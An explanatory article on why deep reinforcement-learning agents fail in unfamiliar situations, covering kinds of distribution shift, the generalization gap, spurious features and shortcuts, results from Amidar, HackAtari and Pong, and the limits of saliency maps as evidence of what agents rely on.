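# Why deep reinforcement-learning agents fail in unfamiliar situations: irrelevant cues and spurious features

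## What counts as an unfamiliar situation for a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often directly from images such as video game frames or the view from a car's camera. These agents have learned Atari games from the screen alone and have beaten champions at Go. But many of them fail when a scene differs from the ones they trained on, even when the change would seem trivial to a person. One explanation is that the network relies on parts of the image that were correlated with reward during training but are irrelevant to the task. Judging this explanation requires knowing what changed, because "unfamiliar" covers several kinds of change, and an agent may handle one and fail at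 another.

### Observation, action and reward

At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment moves to its next state and hands back a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward that the agent collects, and Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the usual discounted form:

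Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … (until the episode ends)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy.

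Learning methods differ in which policy's experience they use, a distinction that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) covers in detail. An on-policy method, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns from the actions its current policy takes. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning or soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn about one policy from experience that a different policy collected, even long ago.

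The state is everything that determines what can happen next, and the observation is what the agent sees of it. The observation is often much larger. The Atari 2600, a game console from 1977, has 1,024 bits of working memory (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*), while one screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours takes 235,200 bits. Much of the screen must therefore be repetition or scenery. There are also far too many possible screens for a table with one entry per screen, so the agent's policy uses a neural network to apply what it has learned from some screens to screens it has not seen.

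In earlier work, Bellemare and colleagues computed each game's background in advance and removed it for one group of their agents. They then gave the learner 28,672 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain colour appeared in a certain tile of the screen. A deep network usually receives the whole picture, including clouds and the score counter. The reward is one number per step and doesn't identify which pixels were relevant to it. The network can therefore come to rely on any pixel pattern that accompanied higher return in the training scenes, whether the pattern was relevant to the task or only coincided with success.

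### Five kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Suppose a small car learns from camera images to drive from a garage to a charging post. Throughout training, the sun shines, the asphalt is dry, the car starts from the same garage, and the post stands under a blue sign at the north end of the main street. After training, any of the following may happen.

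| Kind of shift | In the driving example | What differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | Dusk falls, or the owners repaint their houses | How a given state looks to the camera |
| Changed layout | The car drives in another town | The arrangement of streets and junctions |
| Changed dynamics | Ice makes the same steering command turn the car less | How actions lead from one state to the next |
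| Familiar world, unfamiliar path | A tow truck leaves the car in a side street that it never used | Only the states that the car passes through |
| Changed place for the goal | The post and its sign move to the south end | Where the car can earn its reward |

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts environments by whether the starting state, the observations, the dynamics or the reward can vary. Its example is a self-driving car, which has to handle new places, weather and light, road surfaces and journeys. In the survey's formal model, each version of the environment has a context, which is a seed or a list of settings that stays constant for a whole episode. An agent has to generalize when the contexts in testing differ from those in training.

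The tow truck does not fit that scheme, since the town is exactly as it was. *Breaking Habits* (2025) accordingly separates new trajectories within one environment from changes to rewards, observations or dynamics, though it counts the former as a special case of the wider problem. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a finer division. On-policy states are those that the trained agent actually passes through. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach from the same start. Unreachable states are legitimate situations to which no policy leads, such as the top of a one-way ramp that runs downhill: the car could drive on from there, but only if someone put it there. Their real case is Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid, and they start the agent on a board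 with one line already filled. (An "off-policy state" in this sense has nothing to do with off-policy learning. It is a place that the agent does not normally go, whatever algorithm trained it.)

The last row of the table needs a similar caution. Moving the post changes only the layout if the rule for reward is "reach the post", but if the rule is "reach this point on the map", the reward function itself has changed. This case has its own row because it can distinguish a lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal, since a car may steer perfectly and still drive to the wrong end of the street. The test is fair only if the agent can perceive where the goal now is, so the blue sign moves too.

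Real events rarely fit into just one category. Witty and colleagues ask what would happen if a self-driving car trained on ordinary roads encountered a newly paved one. New asphalt may look darker and also grip differently, so a failure could come from the change in the camera image or the change in physics. Snow also changes both, and in that case the road's appearance is useful evidence about how to brake.

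Shifts also differ in size. The test towns may come from the same source as the training towns and differ only by chance, or they may come from another source altogether. Kirk and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which every element is familiar but the combination is new. A car trained only on sunny days and rainy nights has driven in daylight and in rain, but never on a rainy day. If light and rain always changed together in training, the car had no evidence that they can vary independently.

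### The generalization gap

Researchers commonly use a zero-shot test, in which they put the agent in the changed environment and allow no further training. Some earlier tests were less strict. For example, a benchmark built on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* let agents train for up to a million more time steps on the test levels. In a zero-shot test, a policy with memory can still adjust within an episode.

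The usual summary of such a test is the generalization gap. In the notation of Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, a policy π that trained on n environments has the gap

Gap(π) = (1/n) · [R₁(π) + … + Rₙ(π)] − E[R(π)]

where Rᵢ(π) is its expected return in training environment i, and E[R(π)] is its average return over the whole population from which those environments came. Say the car trained in four towns and earns 90, 84, 88 and 82 there, an average of 86. In a large fresh sample of towns, which stands in for the population, it averages 61. The gap is 86 − 61 = 25.

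A small gap between training and test performance does not prove that an agent is good. An agent that steers a car at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement test performance, never to replace it. The gap is also zero by construction when the training and test environments are identical, so testing an agent only where it trained cannot detect failures in unfamiliar situations.

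The formula also assumes that the training environments are a sample from the population of interest. Kirk and colleagues use a looser version, average training return minus average test return, which can be applied to any test set. But the test environments may then be harder than the training ones. Even a perfect driver needs more time on ice, so part of the lost return would be unrelated to what the agent had learned.

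### Irrelevant features, spurious features and shortcuts

A part of the observation is a task-irrelevant feature if changing it, while everything else stays fixed, never changes which action is best. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on the task. The colour of a house is irrelevant to the car above, for example, but it would matter if the car were instructed to stop at the red house.

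A spurious feature correlates with reward or with the right action in training, but not because of how the task works, so the correlation can break. Suppose a player in a game runs to the right and earns reward for distance. A cloud that drifts at random is irrelevant but not spurious, because it never correlates with progress. A cloud in a backdrop that slides left as the player advances is also irrelevant to when the player should jump, but it is spurious because, in the training levels, its position predicts where the player is and so what comes next. Song and colleagues stress this difference. Earlier benchmarks gave agents a changing background, whereas theirs, for which they provide a formal model, requires the background to correlate with progress.

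If an agent trains on only a handful of levels, a cloud that the game places at random may happen to hang over every pit. The cloud is then a spurious feature in that training set, although nobody designed it to be. With more levels, it would no longer appear over every pit.

Some spurious features are relevant to the task. The car has to see the main street to steer along it, but the north end of the street goes with reward only because of where the post happened to stand.

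A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works only while the training correlation holds. For example, the rule "jump when the second cloud reaches the left edge" gets the player over the pits in a familiar level but fails in a new one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. The narrower sense is more useful here because it specifies the cause of the failure, but it also requires more evidence. Studying the training scenes is enough to identify a spurious feature, while identifying a shortcut requires showing that the policy uses that feature, since the cloud may appear in every frame without affecting what the agent does.

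### The test environments

Much of the evidence comes from a few environments. The Arcade Learning Environment of Bellemare and colleagues turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks. The agent sees the screen, chooses from up to 18 joystick actions, and typically receives the change in score as its reward. Researchers usually train and test an agent on the same game, so to create an unfamiliar situation they have to change the game or the way an episode begins.

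Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with separate training and test levels, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A random seed generates each level. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right, beyond the obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moves the coin to a random accessible spot to test how agents behave when the goal's location changes. Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to 16 arcade-style games, including CoinRun. Its generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when other characters appear. In the standard test, an agent trains on a limited set of levels, 500 or 200 depending on the difficulty setting,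 and is then tested on the full range.

The DeepMind Control Suite (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) consists of simulated bodies, from a pendulum to a humanoid, that an agent must balance or move by applying forces. The suite can give the agent camera images instead of exact positions and speeds, and later variants recolour the objects or shift the camera. It remains a standard benchmark. *V-Simba* (2026), for example, evaluates control from images on 18 of its tasks.

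Duckietown is the closest of these to the driving example. *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele and colleagues, 2020) describes Duckietown's small two-motor robots, whose only sensor is a front camera. They drive through model towns built from modular road pieces, signs and traffic lights. Shi and colleagues run their driving experiments in a simulator that can replace the physical robot.

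How much a failure reveals about its cause depends on the environment in which the agent was tested. In Procgen, a new seed changes the artwork and the layout together, and Kirk and colleagues object that an experimenter who can choose only the seed has little control over what varies. If an agent's return drops on new levels, the experimenter can tell that it has overfitted, but not what it has overfitted to. Environments with separate settings for colour, camera angle or friction allow one change at a time, but they offer less variety than a generator can. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that new benchmarks combine procedural generation with separately adjustable settings.

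## How much performance do trained agents lose when the environment changes?

A trained agent may lose none of its score or all of it, depending on the task and the change, and it can lose all of it even when the change makes a game easier. How large a change looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much performance the agent will lose. The most informative experiments change only one element of a familiar task.

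### Plausible changes to Amidar

In 2018, Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that an experimenter could move the player, shift or remove any of the five enemies, and fill in any of the 88 line segments before play began. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Every training game started from the same board. When they then filled in a single segment before play, the agent collected only about a tenth of its usual reward, even though the board was slightly closer to completion.

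That board is an unreachable state. For comparison, the experimenters also created off-policy states by having the agent take over a game that a person or another agent had begun, or by forcing it to make 10 or 20 random moves. Episodes ended sooner from the unreachable boards. The agent did worst on boards with one to four segments filled in and boards where the player started in a new place. On these it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. It consistently overestimated the value of the altered states, whereas its errors on the normal board were scattered evenly around zero.

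Agents might score lower on a changed board simply because it offers fewer points. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained other agents directly on each kind of changed board. These agents earned 94% of the normal reward with an added segment, 90% with new starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. Most of the reward was still available on these boards. With enemies removed, even agents trained on such boards earned only 14%, so a low score in that condition is weak evidence of poor generalization.

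The loss also depended on how the agent had trained. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward on the changed boards as the standard agent. Training until the reward levelled off made performance on those boards slightly worse.

### Distractors behind control tasks

Other tests keep the task the same and change only the visuals. In 2018, Zhang, Wu and Pineau tested Atari agents against abrupt background changes. In 2021, Stone and colleagues released the Distracting Control Suite, which adds visual distractions to the DeepMind Control Suite. Most of the later work changed the background colour or played a video behind the simulated body.

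Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) used seven kinds of change in *VIGOR*, including changes to background and lighting. They trained agents on clean images and tested them zero-shot on six tasks from the Control Suite and four from Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or fitting a peg into a hole. Their baselines included three widely used methods. DrQ-v2 learns a policy from randomly shifted images, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also learn a model of how the scene will develop. Park and colleagues added their training method, VIGOR, to TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 to make them more robust.

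| Agent | Mean return with distractors, Control Suite | Mean return with distractors, Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |

Agents rarely reach the Control Suite's maximum of 1,000 points per episode even on clean images, so the shortfall from 1,000 doesn't measure how much the distractors reduce performance. Comparing the two versions of TD-MPC2 is more useful. Both learn the clean tasks at about the same speed, but under the same distractors the standard version scores 23% lower than the other on the Control Suite and 69% lower on Robosuite. The distracted images must therefore have contained enough information to earn the higher scores. On Robosuite, the standard version's mean score is 40, but the middle half of its results averages 1.7, so a few good runs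 account for most of the mean.

Stronger disturbances reduce performance more, even for the more robust agent. On two of the Robosuite tasks, TD-MPC2 with VIGOR averaged 332 at the easy setting, 237 at the hard one and 146 at the extreme one. Performance also depends on the type of disturbance. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) combines DreamerV3 with an adapter that processes its images. Across eight control tasks, this agent averaged 744 under one kind of image noise and 536 under blur. On one task, it averaged 929 under simulated frost but 325 under blur. Any single figure for the loss from distractors therefore depends heavily on which distractors the experimenter chose.

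### Games that become easier

Agents tested on blurred scenes may score lower partly because blur makes a scene harder for anyone to read. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by testing agents on simplified games. If a game is no harder than before, added difficulty cannot explain a lower score.

Their tool is HackAtari, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. The Atari games' source code is not public, but researchers have worked out which cells of the console's memory hold the position, colour or speed of many objects. HackAtari overwrites those cells while the game runs. The first version had 50 variations on 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 200 on 33 games.

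Three examples show how widely the variations differ. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. The simplified version stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective shields. The variation moves the shields 1 or 3 pixels to the right, which many people would not notice. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts.

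Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep agents that learn from pixels: DQN, three variants of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Each agent had trained on one unmodified game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second. During training, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, so a memorized sequence of button presses would not work. The agents were then tested on the changed games without further training. The table gives scores for three of the agents and for the people in the accompanying study.

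| Change (original score → changed score) | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | not tested |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
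| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the study calculates a relative change after subtracting what a random player would score:

Change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the agent's and the random player's scores on the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the changed game. A random player scores 138 points in the original Space Invaders and 126 with the shields moved 3 pixels. DQN's change is therefore (349 − 4,035) / 4,035, a loss of 91%. With a 1-pixel shift, DQN loses 70%, but PPO and i-DQN score no lower.

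HackAtari has a second Freeway variation with stationary cars, and its label suggests that they stand at the edge of the screen. In this version, PPO improved from 31 to 39 crossings and M-DQN from 34 to 40, but IMPALA, the only agent to do well in the other version, fell from 33 to 11. The same agents succeeded or failed depending on where the cars stood, so the lack of moving traffic cannot by itself explain the failures.

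Some of the largest losses came from changes in colour alone. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks, PPO fell from 391 points to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. When all the blocks turned red instead, it scored 413. These PPO agents receive the game in greyscale, so a change in colour appears as a change in brightness. In one recoloured version of River Raid, PPO dropped from 16,186 points to 368, while a random player scored 1,476.

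Over the 15 games that people also played, even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10. Nine of these losses are clear from the raw scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored higher than IMPALA in both versions and gained more from the change. Yet over a wider set of 32 variations on 17 games, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. An average measured against experts can stay high despite such large losses because IMPALA started so far ahead of them in some games. When the paddle and ball changed colour in Breakout, its score fell by three quarters, from 303 to 76, which is still about two and a half times the expert's 30.5.

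Simplifying a game can also raise an agent's score. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, holding the flying enemies still raised DQN's score from about 59,000 points to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000, although PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. Decision-tree agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of pixels were steadier than the pixel-based agents, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games.

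### The comparison with people

The claim that these games are simpler is based partly on their design and partly on a study of people recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the experimenters recorded the scores, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Blüml and colleagues chose ordinary players over professionals, who might do well at any new game. They report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Their appendix supports 128, since 160 people finished and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

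People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, mostly by a large margin. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. The contrast with the agents is striking, but the design favours the people. Everyone played the changed game last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning. An example instruction screen also includes a description of the change ("All cars are stopped"), a hint no agent received.

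The percentages also don't show how much the players' original scores differed. People averaged 460 points in the original Kangaroo, against more than 13,000 for PPO, so they had much more room to improve. In Space Invaders, DQN still outscored people after its 91% loss, with 475 points to their 287. The percentages compare how well each player's existing skill carries over to the new version, and a weak player with a simple strategy may have less to lose.

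Ms. Pac-Man fits the argument least well, because people also did worse in the new maze. With random play subtracted, their scores fell by about 37%, and PPO's fell by about 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the people were tired, or that they had settled on a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people had also overfitted to the maze, though much less severely than PPO. In the earlier HackAtari study, which had as few as three people per game, average human scores instead rose from 4,592 to 6,149 in a different maze, with a very wide spread. It is therefore uncertain whether a new maze counts as a simplification for people.

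### From a drop to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This conclusion has direct support in Pong, where earlier work had identified a specific cue in the opponent's paddle. For most of the other games, the evidence is that agents scored lower on an easier version. This rules out added difficulty as the explanation, but it does not identify a spurious feature the agent was using.

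Kangaroo illustrates the gap. Punching monkeys earns points, so an agent that learns to stand and punch has learned something true about how the game is scored. Once the monkeys are gone, the remaining points are higher up, and the agent may never have learned to climb there. A check in the 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues, like the one in the Amidar experiments, supports this reading. They trained some PPO agents on the original games and others directly on the variations, for 10 million frames each.

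| Change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on changed | Trained and tested on changed | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 91 | 2 | 82 | 1 → −13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
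| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In the first three rows, agents that trained on the changed game did well, so the drop in the middle column reflects what agents hadn't learned from the original training. In the last two rows, training on the changed game didn't help at all, because with the dangers gone, the agents never came across a reward to learn from. People found these versions very easy because they could see that the way was clear and keep going to the end of the level.

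Whether a game is "easier" depends on who is learning it. One-armed Boxing was harder than the original for people but almost as easy for a PPO agent that trained on it. Kangaroo without monkeys was trivial for people and impossible for PPO. If a change makes a game easier for people, that is good evidence that a competent player could cope with it, but weaker evidence about what a particular learning algorithm could have learned from its training.

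The shields block shots, so their position is relevant to the task, and a good player should take it into account. DQN's collapse after they moved 3 pixels shows that its policy depends on the exact layout, but not that it was following an irrelevant cue. The ball and paddle in Breakout are also relevant, and matter more than any other object in the game. An agent that fails when they turn red may have depended on their brightness to find them. This would be a fault in recognizing relevant objects, and it could occur without a distracting background.

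People also know before they play that a parked car will not hit anyone and that ladders are for climbing. The HackAtari agents started without such knowledge and learned one game from its pixels and score. Their results show what this kind of training produces, not how the strongest general models of 2026, which have learned from far broader data, would handle the same changes.

### A newer test on rebuilt games

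*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to HackAtari, reimplements more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and tests PPO agents on 15 of them. Because the games' rules are now ordinary program code, experimenters can alter things that HackAtari could not, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. They can also change Freeway's cars into bicycles or its chicken into a frog without affecting how the game plays.

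Agents trained on the unmodified games scored lower under most of the changes, including simplifications. In several games, they failed when only the artwork changed. This makes it unlikely that the earlier failures were caused by editing the console's memory. Several researchers worked on both projects, so this is not a fully independent replication. The sizes of the losses aren't directly comparable, because these agents trained for 10 million steps, a fifth of the 2025 agents' experience, and without the random repetition of actions.

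The average over all changes also combines different kinds of change. One variation of Asteroids penalizes shooting, so an agent that learned to shoot for points will lose points there, however well it understands the scene. A variation of Breakout shrinks the paddle, which makes the game harder for everyone. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and keeping simplifications separate from harder variants.

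## How can one find out which parts of the input an agent relies on?

Researchers usually begin with a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the agent's output. Alternatively, they can change one feature of the scene and see whether the agent behaves differently. A saliency map covers the whole image at once and doesn't require control over the game, so it is a convenient way to look for a shortcut. But the map can make an agent appear to use the right cue when the agent is using another, even in a game as simple as Pong.

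### Three ways to compute a saliency map

A gradient map measures how much the network's output would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. If y is the output, such as the network's score for the action "up", and xₚ is the brightness of pixel p, then the saliency of that pixel is

S(p) = ∂y / ∂xₚ

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, so the method is fast, and the gradient has an exact meaning. However, the maps are often noisy. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict what happens when a whole object moves or disappears. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

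Blurring or masking part of the image tests a larger change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) developed the best-known version for game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They take a frame I and a blurred copy A, and mix them:

I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

The mask M is largest at one chosen point and fades to 0 around it, so only a small patch becomes blurred. They then run the network on both frames and compare the scores it gives to the possible actions:

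S = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

If altering a patch of the screen changes the scores for "up" and "down" from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.4 and 0.9, the saliency of that patch is ½ · (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the screen. Other versions cover the patch completely or use many random masks, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes.

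These methods alter part of the image and record how the network responds, but the alteration can add information as well as remove it. A grey square, for example, adds edges that were not in the scene. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), some agents confused a blurred patch with the target they were looking for. The researchers therefore filled the patch with the same part of an average image computed from many episodes.

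Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It treats the output's value as an amount of relevance, divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, use the rule

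Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ·wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖ·wₖⱼ⁺] · Rⱼ

where xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, or zero if that weight is negative. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 4, and three neurons contribute 6, 2 and −3 to it. The rule ignores the negative contribution and passes back 3 to the first neuron and 1 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

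The resulting maps are sharper than the others. When Beylier's group later compared the methods on a version of Pong, relevance propagation assigned most of the relevance to the paddles, balls and score displays, while the other methods put more than 60% on the background. But nobody knows the correct map for a given network, so a cleaner map is not necessarily a more accurate one. Relevance propagation also never tests an altered image. It divides up credit for the output by a rule that the analyst chose, and this may not predict how the agent would respond if the pixels changed. (Another approach trains a second network to produce a mask, as Shi and colleagues did for driving in Duckietown.)

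Saliency maps are most useful when a shortcut depends on part of the screen that should have no influence. To demonstrate this, Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control networks received random values in those pixels. Both groups reached human-level scores, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, the share who correctly identified the control agent as the more robust of two Breakout players rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them.

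### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A shortcut is much harder to detect when it uses an object that a good player would also watch. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores when the other misses. The first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21.

The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

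Researchers discovered that agents were relying on a spurious cue in Pong when they built an agent whose decisions people could read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as distances, and chooses its actions with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This may be because the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue. Saliency maps of ordinary PPO and DQN agents didn't reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing sensibly.

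Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The deep agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and a DQN agent that had easily beaten the opponent could no longer return the ball. The same failure occurs when the opponent stays visible but stands still. In this variation, the program holds the opponent's paddle in place whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball itself moves as usual. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agents this way:

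| Agent | Score against the normal opponent | Score when the opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The ball was still visible, so missing information cannot explain these losses. The game also remained learnable. In the first HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but agents trained against the freezing opponent reached 18.1. Removing the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects also produced a policy that could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. IMPALA's small loss suggests that the shortcut is not inevitable, though its normal score was also lower than most of the others'.

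The maps missed the shortcut because they show that an object influences the agent's output, but not what information the network takes from it. In normal play, the ball and the opponent are almost always at the same height, so the rules "move to the ball's height" and "move to the opponent's height" lead to nearly the same actions, and one cannot tell which rule the agent follows by watching it. A map may not help either. One agent might track the ball and use the opponent's position only to aim a shot past it. Another might take the height from the opponent and use the ball only to time its return. For either agent, blurring the ball or the opponent would change the output, so the map would highlight both.

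Freezing the opponent separates its height from the ball's. An agent that follows the ball should still return it, while one that follows the opponent should miss. Most of the agents missed. Researchers use the same logic with language models when they compare responses to two prompts that differ in a single detail.

The experiment doesn't reveal the agents' exact rule. An opponent that stands still while the ball approaches is new to them, which may account for some of the loss. A stricter test would move the opponent's paddle to a chosen wrong height and check whether the agent's paddle goes there too.

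### Counterfactual tests of saliency maps

Years earlier, Greydanus and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from a map of a Pong agent that won more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, and that it hardly needed to watch the ball or the opponent because both moved so predictably. The later experiments make overfitting plausible, but the map alone was not enough to show it.

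In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. The papers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned. Only three claims had further experimental evidence, which for one of them consisted of more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

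Atrey and colleagues also explain why blurring a patch of the image is a poor substitute for changing the game's state. Blurring changes only the pixels, and it can produce an image that the game would never draw. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its response to them may reveal little about normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state and let the game draw the new frame. This requires care too, because an intervention can change more than the experimenter intended. For instance, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

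They ran three tests on agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy algorithm, using editable versions of Breakout and Amidar. The first examined a well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel, a gap through the wall of bricks that lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location. This test measured only changes in the saliency map, so it weakens the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels but does not show whether it does.

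The second test, in the game Amidar, did measure behaviour. The maps highlighted the score display about as strongly as the player's own character. The score doesn't affect where the player should go, but it rises as the game proceeds, so an agent that follows a fixed route could use it to track how far along the route it is. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early. The agent was therefore sensitive to an irrelevant part of the screen, which was consistent with the maps. Yet the saliency of the display stayed almost the same under all four changes. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27, so one could not tell from the maps which changes would reduce the reward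 most.

In the third test, the experimenters checked their impression from watching the maps that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This impression was mostly mistaken. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves, the correlation almost vanished, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.04.

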